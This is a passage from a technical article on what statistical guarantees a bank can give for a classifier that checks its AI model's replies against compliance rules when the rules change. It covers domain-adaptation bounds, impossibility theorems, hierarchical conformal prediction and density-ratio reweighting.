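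The proof uses the divergence for only two classifiers, the checker h and the ideal classifier k. Since the operator knows h, they can keep it fixed and vary only the other classifier when searching for the largest difference. Acuna and colleagues use a discrepancy of this kind, which is never larger than the version that varies both. This discrepancy still doesn't help the bank if the class is a large network, because some classifier in the class agrees with the checker on every old pair and contradicts it on every new one.

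Rosenfeld and Garg turned the idea into a practical method in 2023 by also shrinking the class. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The critic can only be a linear function of the original network's internal features or of its logits (the raw outputs it converts into probabilities). The critic's extra disagreement on new inputs replaces the divergence. The method assumes that the true labelling's extra disagreement with the original classifier is no larger than the critic's.

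Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that where old and new inputs overlap, the training objective rewards this critic both for agreeing and for disagreeing, which makes it more pessimistic than necessary. Their version gives less weight to disagreement on new inputs that look like old ones. They tested both methods on ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments. The table shows their results for networks trained without forcing old and new features to look alike.

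| Method | Average gap from true accuracy | Share of cases in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, internal features | 28 points | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, logits | 15 points | 99% |
| Mishra and Liu, internal features | 25 points | 99% |
| Mishra and Liu, logits | 12 points | 93% |

These bounds are informative, which is progress. But Mishra and Liu's tightest version held only 93% of the time at a 99% confidence level, so its assumptions must sometimes fail. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that the bound's accuracy also depends critically on finding the critic that disagrees most. A training objective can lead to a weaker critic even with unlimited data, which makes the bound on error too low.

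Mishra and Liu also set λ to zero by assuming that old and new inputs share one correct labelling. This assumption fails for the bank's fixed-rule checker, whose λ is at least 8%. It may be reasonable for a rule-reading checker, but a linear critic can still make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose one internal feature is zero for every old rule and positive for the wider ban. A critic that gives this feature a large weight could match the checker on every old pair and flag every new one. If the checker passes 85% of the new pairs, the two disagree on that 85%, and the bound on the checker's error is 88%. Mishra and Liu's correction would not help here, because this feature leaves no overlap between old and new inputs.

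The bound can exceed the true error even when neither the rule nor the replies have changed. Suppose reviewers are inconsistent, so that the best classifier in the class has an error of 10% under any rule, and the bank uses that classifier. The divergence is zero, but λ is 20% because it counts the same 10% twice. Adding the classifier's own 10% error gives a bound of 30%, three times the true error. Mansour and colleagues noticed this problem, and their own bound gives the correct 10% in this example. But it replaces λ with the disagreement between the best classifier under the old rule and the best under the new one, which can be large even when a third classifier does well under both rules.

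Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes part of the excess by changing what the checker is trained to do. Compare the checker with any reference classifier in the class. The checker should disagree with it on new cases no more often than the reviewers' labels disagree with it on old cases. The largest excess over all reference classifiers is the shift multiaccuracy error, and it requires no labels from the new setting. By the triangle inequality, with k as the reference classifier:

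new error ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ

If training makes the shift multiaccuracy error close to zero, the bound in the example with inconsistent reviewers falls from 30% to about 20%. This applies to a checker trained to make that error small, and an existing checker may not qualify. Stavropoulos also notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case and that nobody can generally estimate it without labels from the new setting. The result also doesn't solve the problem of an unseen rule text, because a large network can fit the old labels and contradict the checker on every new pair, which makes the shift multiaccuracy error close to 1.

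The bank already has one very small class, the set of all possible thresholds on its frozen checker's violation score. For this class, half the HΔH-divergence is the largest difference, across all score intervals, between the share of old pairs and the share of new pairs that fall in the same interval. An unfamiliar rule text does not necessarily make this difference large. In an example where 10% of replies violate the old rule and 18% violate a wider ban, two checkers are both perfect under the old rule. The first understands the wider ban and gives high scores to 18% of replies, so its divergence term is 8 points and its λ is zero. The second ignores the new text and still gives high scores to the same 10%, so its divergence term is zero and its λ is 8%. The bound is 8% for both, but the first makes no errors under the wider ban, while the second misses 8 of every 18 violations.

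## Can anything be guaranteed without labelled cases under the new rule?

The bound on new error contains λ, which nobody can measure without cases judged under the new rule. But that bound applies even to a naive checker that learns from old cases and ignores everything else. A cleverer method could also study unlabelled new cases, which the bank has in plenty. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered a learner that gets as many labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones as it likes and can use them in any way. They proved two theorems about it:

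- Covariate shift and a small λ together do not guarantee success.
- Covariate shift and a small divergence together do not guarantee success either.

In both settings, for every learner and any number of cases, there is a set of correct verdicts that satisfies the premises but gives the learner at least a one-half probability of getting at least half of the new cases wrong.

### Alternating points on a line

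The proof uses points on a line, which can stand for the bank's replies. Suppose the bank scores replies from 0 to 1 by how strongly the wording favours a product. The 50 old replies all went to existing customers and scored 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. Reviewers found every one compliant. The bank now opens the assistant to people who are not yet customers, and the scores of their 50 replies alternate with the old ones, at 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.00. The only checkers available flag every reply that scores at or above some threshold.

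As in the earlier example of odd and even hundredths, any stretch between two thresholds contains almost equal numbers of old and new replies, so half the HΔH-divergence is 2%. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no reply appears with two different verdicts.

Now suppose that every new reply is a violation. A checker with no errors on the old replies must have a threshold above 0.99, so it catches at most the reply at 1.00 and misses the other 49, an error of 98% on the new replies. Lowering the threshold doesn't reduce the total error, because each extra violation caught adds a false alarm on an old reply. λ is therefore also 98%.

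The bank can't predict this from its data. Rule A might allow such replies to anyone, while rule B allows them only to existing customers. The two rules agree on all 50 old replies and disagree on all 50 new ones, so the bank's data are identical under both. Every new reply that its checker flags is an error under rule A, and every one that it passes is an error under rule B. The two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, and no learner can guarantee a much lower error rate on the new replies than tossing a coin for each one would give.

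The example also shows why you can't work out λ from unlabelled data. Under rule A, "pass everything" is always right and λ is zero, but under rule B λ is 98%.

Letting the checker see whether the recipient is a customer reduces λ to zero but raises half the divergence to 100%. The class then contains a perfect checker for each rule, so λ is zero whichever rule applies. But it also contains two checkers that agree on every old reply and disagree on every new one, which is why the divergence rises. The bank still can't tell rule A from rule B, and the theorem about a small λ now applies.

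Ben-David and colleagues prove that theorem without enlarging the class. In their construction, with numbers chosen for convenience, the lowest 97% of old scores belong to compliant cases, the next 2% to violations and the top 1% to compliant cases again. All the new cases fall in the gaps between scores in that top 1%. If the new cases are compliant, passing everything misclassifies 2% of the old cases and none of the new ones. If they are violations, a threshold just below the old violations misclassifies 1% of the old cases and none of the new ones. λ is at most 2% either way, but the correct verdict on every new case is different.

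Old and new cases never coincide in these examples, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that the results don't depend on this. Every missing case could be given a very small probability without changing the behaviour that the examples demonstrate, because a sample of practical size would still be unlikely to contain the cases that matter.

Both theorems assume covariate shift, so it does not prevent the failures they describe. When the divergence and λ are both small, the upper bound already guarantees success without that assumption, so Ben-David and colleagues call it "in a sense irrelevant" here. This weakens the hopeful view of rule-reading checkers, because that view relied on covariate shift.

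### How far unlabelled cases can help

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, gave the learner much stronger premises and still found that it could need enormous samples. In one of their theorems, the divergence is zero and every new case is at least half as likely among the old cases as among the new. The learner even knows that the new cases are either all violations or all compliant, so a single labelled new case would settle the matter. Without one, the old and new samples together must contain at least

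√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

cases, where N is the number of possible cases, ε the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose there are N possible replies, and half of them are violations with no pattern to them. Old replies come from all N, while new replies come either only from the violating half or only from the compliant half. An old label helps only if the same reply appears in both samples, which takes samples of roughly √N replies. For a trillion possible replies, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 890,000 cases. Real text allows far more than a trillion replies, since even ten words from a vocabulary of a thousand allow 10³⁰ combinations.

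Real rules have patterns, but assuming some smoothness isn't enough to fix this. Redko and colleagues report a version in which each case is a point with d features between 0 and 1, and two cases with different verdicts must be at least 1/L apart. N in the formula then becomes (L + 1)^d. With L = 3 and 50 features, the learner needs about 10¹⁵ cases.

Ben-David and Urner prove that, in certain settings, most of these cases can be unlabelled new ones, and the number of labelled old cases needed drops to what ordinary learning requires.

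Sometimes unlabelled new cases are necessary. Suppose a rule requires quoted interest rates to lie within a published band, and the bank wants a checker with a single cut-off, which can catch rates on only one side of the band. A third of the old replies are below the band, a third inside and a third above. Half the new replies are inside and the other half are all on one side, but the bank doesn't know which side. Whatever cut-off it picks, the checker will be wrong about half the new replies in one of the two situations. A few unlabelled new replies would show which side it is, and no number of labelled old replies can replace them. Redko and colleagues give the general theorem for linear classifiers with any number of features.

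Unlabelled cases help much less when the new cases lie outside the old data's support, meaning the set of cases that could have occurred before. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) proves that old labels then add almost nothing to the accuracy a learner can guarantee, even if it knows exactly how common every old and new input is. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) proves a similar result for internal features chosen on old data. For each new domain outside the support where these features do better than a constant feature, which is the same for every input and so carries no information, there are many where they do worse.

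This comparison gives equal weight to every possible set of verdicts, including absurd ones, and banks don't choose rules that way. So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on old data alone, but like an empty bound, it doesn't imply that a checker will fail.

### Can the text of the rule replace the labels?

The bank couldn't distinguish rules A and B because its learner didn't receive their wording as input. A rule-reading checker does, so if rule B contains the words "existing customers only" and rule A doesn't, its input differs between the two situations and the proof no longer applies. Here a few words replace 50 labels, which is the best argument for expecting more from a rule-reading checker than from a fixed-rule one.

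But the checker learned to read rules from old texts, and two ways of reading can agree on every old text and differ on the new one. For example, one might count a person with a pending application as an existing customer, and the other might not. To rule out the wrong reading, the bank has to assume that words and grammar work in the new rule as they did in the old ones, and that the checker has learned how they work. The first assumption is reasonable for ordinary English, but the second is less safe, because the image checkers that failed on the reversed privacy rule had received its text.

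A perfect reader would still have trouble if the text did not settle the verdict. Suppose a rule forbids putting pressure on customers, and a draft reply points out that an offer ends on Friday. One regulator might treat any deadline as pressure, while another might object only to false ones. Out of every 100 replies, say 10 are violations on both interpretations, 12 only on the strict one, and 78 on neither. The checker sees the same words whichever interpretation is in force, so its errors under the two add up to at least 12%, and at least one of them is 6% or more. (People disagreed with the coded verdicts about as often in the test built from policy flips.)

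The bank can still limit its miss rate if it accepts more false alarms. Flagging all 12 disputed replies catches every violation among them under either interpretation, but under the lenient one it wrongly flags 12 of the 90 compliant replies, or 13%. Passing all 12 would miss 12 of the 22 violations under the strict interpretation.

If the bank has some idea of which interpretation will prevail, it can use the expected error instead of the worst case. With a 70% chance of the lenient interpretation, passing the disputed replies gives an expected error of 3.6% (30% of 12%), and no checker can do better. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) proves a similar general result, that a learner's minimum risk is set by the uncertainty about new labels that remains after it has seen all its data. A court ruling or written guidance could reduce that uncertainty, but more old cases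 under the same ambiguous rule could not.

### Interpretation as an omitted variable

An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, identify two ways this happens in language models. The factor may be outside the text, such as an attribute of the people who labelled it. A regulator's unwritten interpretation is also outside the text. Or the factor may be in the text but missing from the model's internal representation. A checker has this problem if its features don't capture an "unless" clause, even though any human reader could see the clause.

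Lin and colleagues assume that covariate shift holds once the omitted variables are included. It may then fail for the features that the model has, so an estimate of new error that adjusts only for those features can be too optimistic. They add a margin for the worst case:

worst-case error = adjusted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The operator can calculate σ and ν from data. σ measures how poorly the features predict the checker's errors, and ν grows as the old and new features become less alike. The other three terms depend on the omitted variables. C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in errors that these variables would explain, and C_D² measures how much they add to the difference between old and new cases. ρ, which is at most 1, measures how closely the two effects are correlated.

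For example, suppose the adjusted estimate is 5%, σ is 0.22 and ν is 1.4. If the omitted variables would explain 9% of the unexplained variation (C_Y = 0.3), C_D is 0.5 and ρ is 1, the margin is 4.6 points. The bank must then allow for a worst-case error of 9.6%, nearly double the estimate, even though the omitted variables are fairly weak.

Lin and colleagues found that models trained against this worst case performed better on new data than models with standard adjustments. But the operator has to choose plausible values for the three unknown terms by comparison with observed data, or infer them from labelled new cases. The method also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of text and omitted variables that can occur now must have been possible before. It could suit a bank that sends more of its cases to a strict office whose past decisions are already in the data. A new rule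 text or an unprecedented court ruling violates the overlap condition, so the formula gives no finite margin.

### Premises that would be enough

The upper bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are enough for a guarantee. Several other sets of premises are also enough, and each uses a different assumption in place of the missing labels.

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives a simple one. Assume covariate shift, and let C be the lowest ratio, over all new cases, of a case's old probability to its new probability. If C is above zero, then for every classifier:

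new error ≤ old error / C

If no case has become more than twice as common, C is at least one half, and a checker with 1% error on the old cases has at most 2% error on the new ones. The guarantee becomes useless if the error on the old cases can't be made small, for instance because reviewers are inconsistent. For a rule text that has never appeared before, C is zero, so the bound guarantees nothing.

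The bank can compare small regions instead of individual cases if similar cases have the same verdict. Assume covariate shift, a ratio of at least C in every small region, and a distance of at least 1/L between cases with different verdicts. A checker that copies the verdict of the nearest of m old cases then has an expected error of at most

(4L√d / C) · m^(−1/(d + 1))

where d is again the number of features. With L = 3 and C = ½, an expected error of 5% takes about 300 million labelled old cases for two features and about 10³⁵ for ten. The premises are sufficient, but the guarantee is of practical use only when very few features matter.

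Kpotufe and Martinet also assume smoothness, but let old cases become scarce near the new ones, as long as their share falls no faster than a fixed power of the distance as that distance shrinks. This condition can hold even when the divergence is large. For example, transfer is possible from old cases that fill a cube to new ones on a flat slice through it, but not in the other direction. An operator could therefore hope to transfer from a broad range of cases to a special type within it, but not from the special type to the broad range.

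For a new rule, the most relevant assumptions concern the features the checker extracts from the rule and the reply. Ruan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited old data, two conditions on these features are enough to ensure that the predictor that is best on old data is also best on new data. The same feature values must be possible under the old and new rules, and a single predictor based on those features must be as accurate as possible under both. Under their assumptions, these conditions are also necessary to guarantee that every predictor that is best on old data will also be best on new data.

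For the bank, the features must therefore capture everything the verdict depends on, including the regulator's interpretation, and the checker must extract them correctly from the new text. The wider ban on recommending kinds of product would meet the support condition if, for example, an old insurance rule had banned recommending kinds of policy and the checker represented both bans in the same way. If the old rules covered only named products, the new text would produce a feature value with no labelled examples.

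## What can be promised if the rules themselves are a random sample?

Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility proofs work because the correct verdicts under the new rule can be any that fit the old data, including those on which the learner does worst. But if the bank's old rules and its new one are all random draws from one large population, the new rule may still be hard for the checker, but it is no more likely to be the hardest than any of the old rules. The bank can then use the old rules to estimate how much the checker's performance varies between rules, and it can choose a threshold that allows for this variation without needing labelled cases under the new rule.

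The premise is again exchangeability, applied to rules instead of cases. It requires the new rule to be like one picked at random from the whole set, but places no conditions on what the rules contain or how they resemble each other.

### From learning across tasks to calibrating across rules

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, started from a similar premise, that each task, such as recognising one person's face, is a random draw from an "environment" of tasks. The learner sees labelled examples from several tasks and chooses a class of classifiers. It succeeds to the extent that the best classifier in that class does well on a new task, averaged over the environment. Baxter proved that a class that does well on enough tasks, with enough examples of each, will probably do well on new ones too.

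Picking the best classifier from the class normally requires labelled examples of the new task. A rule-reading checker doesn't need them because it is given the text of the rule, so the class can consist of that one checker. Baxter's average is then the checker's expected error under a new rule.

The theorem's numbers are far too large for the bank. To bring the average error within 5 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 520,000 tasks and 25,600 examples of each, even when the learner has almost nothing to choose between. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Baxter also points out that a learner can do well on average and still do very badly on some tasks. For example, a learner with a 50% error on one task in ten and no errors on the rest has an average error of 5%.

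Calibration needs far fewer rules because it sets only a threshold. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extended conformal prediction to data that come in groups, such as repeated measurements of several patients. For the bank, each rule is a group and its violations are the measurements.

Suppose the bank has 19 old rules that played no part in training, with 500 labelled violations of each. Violations of the same rule tend to resemble each other, so the next violation, which breaks a new rule, is not like a random one of these 9,500. The bank therefore can't pool all the scores and calibrate as before. Dunn and colleagues' simplest remedy is to pick one violation at random from each old rule. Those 19 scores and the next violation's score are exchangeable. If the bank sets the threshold at the lowest of the 19, it misses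 the next violation only if that violation scores lowest of all 20, which has a 5% probability.

This discards 9,481 labelled violations, and the threshold depends heavily on which violations the bank happens to keep. In a simulation with 100 groups, Dunn and colleagues repeated the selection 1,000 times on the same data, and the lower end of a 90% prediction interval varied from −3.6 to −1.7.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give a method that uses every case. It assumes hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that the groups are exchangeable and so are the cases within each group. With m calibration rules, each rule gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), divided equally among its violations. The remaining 1/(m + 1) is reserved for the new rule and counted as missed. The bank then picks the highest threshold at which the total missed weight, including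 this reserve, is at most 5%. With 99 rules, the reserve takes up one of the five percentage points, so the miss rate averaged over the calibration rules can be at most about 4%. With 19 rules, it takes up all five, so the threshold has to be the lowest score of any calibration violation.

The reserve matters when there are few groups. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with an 80% coverage target and ten calibration groups, their method covered 85.5% of new cases. A method from Dunn and colleagues that averages over the groups without a reserve covered 76.6%. With 50 calibration groups, the two methods covered 81.3% and 79.5%.

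### A promise about one violation or about most of them

Lee and colleagues guarantee that the probability of missing a single violation of the new rule is at most 5%, averaged over all the rules that might have been drawn. A checker could meet this guarantee while missing every violation of one rule in 20, as long as it caught every violation of the others. That may be acceptable to someone who faces many rules with one case under each. The bank faces one new rule and thousands of replies, so its checker could miss every violation for months.

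Duchi and colleagues therefore define a second kind of guarantee, which covers most of the cases in a new environment at once. For the bank, it would be that with 95% probability, the checker misses at most 5% of the violations that come up under the new rule. Their split conformal method, adapted to miss rates, has four steps:

1. Divide the old rules at random into two sets. Train the checker on one set and freeze it. Keep the other set, of m rules, for calibration.
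2. Find a separate threshold for each calibration rule from its own labelled violations, with the same calculation that gave the bank its original threshold for a 5% miss rate.
3. Sort the m thresholds from lowest to highest and take the j-th lowest, where j is δ(m + 1) rounded down and δ is the chance of failure that the bank accepts.
4. Use that threshold under the new rule.

To see why this works, suppose the bank could also calculate the new rule's own threshold. The checker can miss more than 5% of the new rule's violations only if the threshold in use is higher than the new rule's own. In that case, the new rule's threshold is among the j lowest of all m + 1 thresholds. Under exchangeability, the chance of that is at most j/(m + 1), which is no more than δ.

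The bank could also derive this second guarantee from the first, but it would need many more rules. If the average miss rate is at most 0.25%, then at most one rule in 20 can have a miss rate above 5%. To guarantee that average with Lee and colleagues' method, the reserve alone must be at most 0.25%, which requires at least 399 rules.

### Why 95% confidence takes 19 rules

Short of flagging everything, the safest threshold the method can choose is the lowest of the m calibration rules' thresholds. It fails when the new rule is harder than every calibration rule, which has probability 1/(m + 1) if there are no ties. Keeping that probability to at most δ takes at least 1/δ − 1 calibration rules, which is 9 for 90% confidence, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Each rule also needs at least 19 labelled violations, the usual minimum for a 5% target. Further violations of the same rules make each rule's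 threshold more precise but can't reduce the 1/(m + 1), because they carry no information about how other rules differ.

Duchi and colleagues ran into this limit when they predicted levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, from electrode readings. They had 15 electrodes with about 20,000 readings each, and used five electrodes in each run to build the predictor. When they asked for a chance of failure below 33%, the method returned the entire possible range, from 0 to 2,000. Splitting the five electrodes in half left only two for calibration, so the method couldn't give a narrower range for any chance of failure below 1/(2 + 1), or 33%.

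Only rules held out of training count towards the 19. A bank that can't hold out that many could use Duchi and colleagues' other method, which trains a separate checker for each old rule, leaving that rule out of the checker's training, so that every rule can serve for calibration. The bank would have to run all the checkers on every reply and flag the reply if any checker flagged it. In the electrode experiment, this method gave narrower predictions than the four-step method, but it was more cautious than the four-step method when there were more environments.

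The 95% is also an average over the sets of calibration rules that the bank might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set of 19 may fail on more than 5% of future rules. If the draws are independent, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the 19 rules are an easy set whose lowest threshold fails on more than one future rule in ten. To be 95% sure that the threshold fails on no more than one future rule in 20, the bank would need 59 calibration rules.

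### The price in false alarms

The hardest of the 19 rules sets the threshold for every new rule, including easy ones. A simple model illustrates the effect. Suppose the scores of compliant replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of violations follow the same curve shifted upwards. The shift averages 3 across rules, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that each rule has plenty of labelled violations.

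| Guarantee | Calibration rules | Approximate false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on an average rule's own violations | none | 9% |
| At most a 5% chance of missing one violation | very many | 12% |
| Miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 19 | 33% |
| Miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | very many | 30% |
| Miss rate of at most 5%, with 99% confidence | 99 | 46% |

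At the threshold in the third row, the checker would miss only about 0.5% of violations under an average new rule, a tenth of what the bank is willing to accept, but it would raise more false alarms. Collecting more rules would barely help, because most of the extra false alarms come from real differences between rules. If the spread between rules were half as large, the false-alarm rate would fall from 33% to about 19%.

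The guarantee about one violation can be met without flagging many compliant replies only when there are many rules. With 19 rules and 100 violations of each, Lee and colleagues' method would flag more than three-quarters of compliant replies in this model. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) also note in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that the method can be conservative with few groups (here, rules). Their own version reduces the problem by using a few observations from the new group.

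Duchi and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs from 219 camera traps, which averaged 874 images each. The task was to name a set of species that included the animal pictured. They used 50 cameras for training and calibration and tested on the other 169. With that many cameras, 95% confidence was possible, and the coverage held. But the sets were particularly large when the method had to succeed on nearly every camera. Duchi and colleagues attribute this to a few unusually difficult environments, which largely determine the size of the sets even in ordinary new environments.

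Compliance rules may well include such outliers, like the reversed privacy rule among the 12 policies that Song and colleagues held out of training. An operator who calibrated on those 12 policies could get at most 92% confidence, and the reversed rule would probably push the threshold so low that the checker flagged nearly everything. Using the second-lowest threshold would avoid this but reduce the confidence to 85%.

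*UniGuard* (2026) also suggests that thresholds vary between rule sets. It tuned a checker to decide a case only when its confidence passed a threshold, and to pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. It set the threshold so that the checker decided at least 80% of cases in the development data. On three unfamiliar tests, including DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench, the checker decided only 34% to 42%. After training designed to make its confidence more reliable, it decided 73% to 78%. These figures concern confidence, not miss rates. The tests also differed in format, so the rules may not account for all of the drop.

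### No guarantee for one particular rule

Once the bank has the new rule, it would like a guarantee about that rule, not about a random draw from the population. Duchi and colleagues prove that this is essentially impossible without further assumptions. They consider numerical predictions whose interval has the same width for every case in an environment, and a population in which no single environment is common. A method that guaranteed its coverage for each particular environment with 95% probability would, in almost every environment, have to return an infinitely wide interval at least 95% of the time. For a checker, that is equivalent to flagging everything. The interval must be so wide because the calibration sample will almost certainly contain nothing from the environment in question, and without assumptions about how environments resemble each other, data from other environments could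 be irrelevant to it.

The bank can get a partial guarantee by naming groups of rules in advance, much as it could calibrate pension replies separately. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) proves that guarantees for each group can all hold at once, even if the groups overlap. Duchi and colleagues extend the idea to environments, so the bank could ask for 95% confidence both among privacy rules and among rules with exceptions.

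This requires many rules. In Gibbs and colleagues' bound, coverage within a group can exceed its target by up to the number of groups divided by (n + 1) times the group's share, where n is now the number of calibration rules. With 99 rules and five equally common groups, that is 25 percentage points, so the bound doesn't rule out flagging everything within a group. With 999 rules, the excess is at most 2.5 points. A group with no old rules gets no useful guarantee.

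### Are real rules a random sample?

As Mallick and colleagues state the premise, a group's identity must carry no information that would distinguish the test group from the others. Rules often fail this condition, and the effect on the guarantee depends on the reason.

Regulators often write a rule because something new has gone wrong, so the latest rule is not like one picked at random from the set. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) identifies drift over time as a notable way exchangeability can fail, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that even a minor shift invalidates the standard guarantee. The drift will probably hurt the bank, because new rules will tend to concern harms that existing checks miss. If the checks had caught the harm, the regulator might not have needed a new rule. Suppose the new rule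 is three times as likely as any one of the 19 old rules to be the hardest. The chance of failure is then 3/22, or 14%, instead of 5%.

The bank can look for such a trend by sorting its old rules by date. If the three hardest of 19 rules are also the three most recent, chance is a poor explanation, because this would happen with probability 1 in 969 if the rules were exchangeable. Finding no trend is weaker evidence, since the next rule may be the first to break the pattern. Online methods instead aim for the right coverage on average over time. They could suit a bank that receives a steady flow of rules and learns afterwards how the checker did on each, but they give no guarantee for the next rule.

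Legislators and compliance departments also copy rules from each other. Copying alone does not violate exchangeability, which allows rules to depend on each other as long as their order carries no information. If the new rule is as likely to be a copy as any old one was, the guarantee still holds on average. The guarantee becomes misleading when the bank knows that the new rule is not a copy. Suppose the 19 old rules are close variants of only four templates, and the new rule comes from a fifth. The bank then has four independent examples of how templates differ, and the chance that the fifth is the hardest is 1/5. It would need 19 templates for 95% confidence, however many variants of each it has. This also matters for synthetic policies such as those in PolicyGuardBench, which all came from one language model.

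The people bound by rules often help choose them, which can make the true miss rate lower or higher than promised. If a bank persuades its regulator to adopt a rule that software can check more easily than the old ones, the miss rate will be lower. But the bank usually chooses the calibration rules as well. Suppose it has 25 suitable rules, sets aside the six on which its checker does worst as "unrepresentative", and calibrates on the remaining 19. It will report 95% confidence, but the threshold has a 27% chance of failing, because it fails if the new rule is among the seven hardest of the 26 (the original 25 plus the new one).

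Selection can happen unintentionally. A rule enters the calibration set only if reviewers have found at least 19 violations of it, which favours rules whose violations are common or easy to recognise. Mallick and colleagues assume that the number of cases in a group is unrelated to what those cases are like, but that assumption is probably false here.

The bank can make the premise true in one situation. Suppose it enters a new country and must follow a rulebook of 200 rules from the first day. It draws 19 of them by lot, and its reviewers label at least 19 violations of each, or at least 361 in total. Because the bank chose the 19 rules at random, they are exchangeable with a rule picked at random from the other 181, regardless of who wrote the rules or why. On average, the resulting threshold will fail on at most nine of those 181 rules, though the bank won't know which ones.

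## Can a threshold set on old rules be corrected for the new one?

If the new rule can't be treated as a random draw from the old ones, the bank still has the threshold it set on 499 old violations and plenty of unlabelled replies from the new situation. It can keep the threshold and offer a weaker guarantee, use the unlabelled replies to adjust the threshold, or send uncertain replies to a person for review. These options can handle covariate shift, where only the mix of cases changes, but not labelling shift, where the correct verdicts change.

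### Promising less

The miss rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between old and new violations, because that distance limits the change in the probability of any event, including a score below the threshold. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, prove a theorem of this form for software that stops a long computation once its answer is probably good enough. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − α on the old distribution holds with probability at least 1 − α − ρ on any distribution within distance ρ. If a threshold is guaranteed to catch at least 95% of old violations, it is therefore guaranteed to catch at least 65% of new ones when the distance is 0.30, but there is no guarantee when the distance is 1.

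If the bank knew the distance, it could compensate by calibrating more strictly. For a distance of at most 0.03, it would aim for 2% misses instead of 5%, so it would set the threshold at the 10th lowest of the 499 scores instead of the 25th. Once the distance reaches 0.05, the bank can guarantee at most 5% misses only by flagging every reply.

The wider ban on recommending kinds of product is far beyond that point, because eight of every 18 violations under it are of a new kind. The distance is 0.44 and the bound on the miss rate is 49%. The miss rate would be nearly that high, at 47%, if the checker passed every violation of the new kind and missed 5% of the others.

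For a rule-reading checker, the new text alone makes the distance between old and new inputs 1. But the threshold applies only to scores, so the bank can use the distance between the scores of old and new violations, which may be small if the checker reads the new rule well. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and new violations score half a standard deviation lower than old ones. The distance is then about 0.20 and the bound is 25%, while the true miss rate is 13%. The bank can't calculate the bound or the true miss rate without labelled violations of the new rule.

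Barber and colleagues proved a more general version in 2023, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. This version allows the old cases to have different weights, and the loss is then a weighted average of distances, one per old case. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if that case and the new one swapped places. If half of the old violations have a distance of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, the loss is about 30 percentage points with equal weights, but only about 10 if the second half gets no weight. However, the bank must choose the weights without knowing the distances.

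### Reweighting the old violations

If the bank knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can correct the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by a density ratio, which is the case's probability among the new inputs divided by its probability among the old ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups whose frequencies change. Suppose 400 of the bank's 500 old violations concern investments and 100 concern pensions, and the old threshold misses 8 of the investment violations (2%) and 16 of the pension violations (16%). The bank then starts serving people close to retirement, and pensions come to account for 60% of violations. At the old threshold, the overall miss rate would rise from about 5% to about 10%.

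Each pension violation now gets a weight of 60/20 = 3, and each investment violation a weight of 40/80 = 0.5, so the old violations weigh 500 in total. A new pension reply adds a weight of 3, which the method counts as missed to be safe. The bank picks the highest threshold at which the missed weight, including that 3, is at most 5% of 503, or about 25. The threshold could then miss, for example, seven old pension violations and two old investment violations.

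The bank can estimate the ratios without anyone judging the new replies, by training a second classifier to tell new replies from old ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a reply a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Ratios estimated on all replies also work for violations alone, as long as the correct verdict on each reply has not changed. Restricting the data to violations then multiplies every ratio by the same constant, which cancels out.

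With the right ratios and unchanged verdicts, the guarantee holds exactly, but the weighting reduces precision. In this example, the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) falls from 500 to 250. Rare groups can reduce precision further. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a group that is 21 times as common among the new cases as among the old. Its ratios imply that the group grows only from about 0.05% of cases to about 1%. But in guarantees that scale with the largest ratio, the whole calibration set counts as 21 times smaller, which would reduce the bank's 499 violations to about 24.

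Reweighting also requires overlap between old and new inputs. A rule-reading checker has no such overlap under the wider ban, so every new pair of rule and reply has an infinite ratio. The new pair's own weight then uses up the whole 5%, and only a threshold that flags everything keeps the guarantee. A fixed-rule checker's inputs are just the replies, which haven't changed, so every ratio is 1. Correction therefore leaves its threshold unchanged, and the miss rate can still be 47%.

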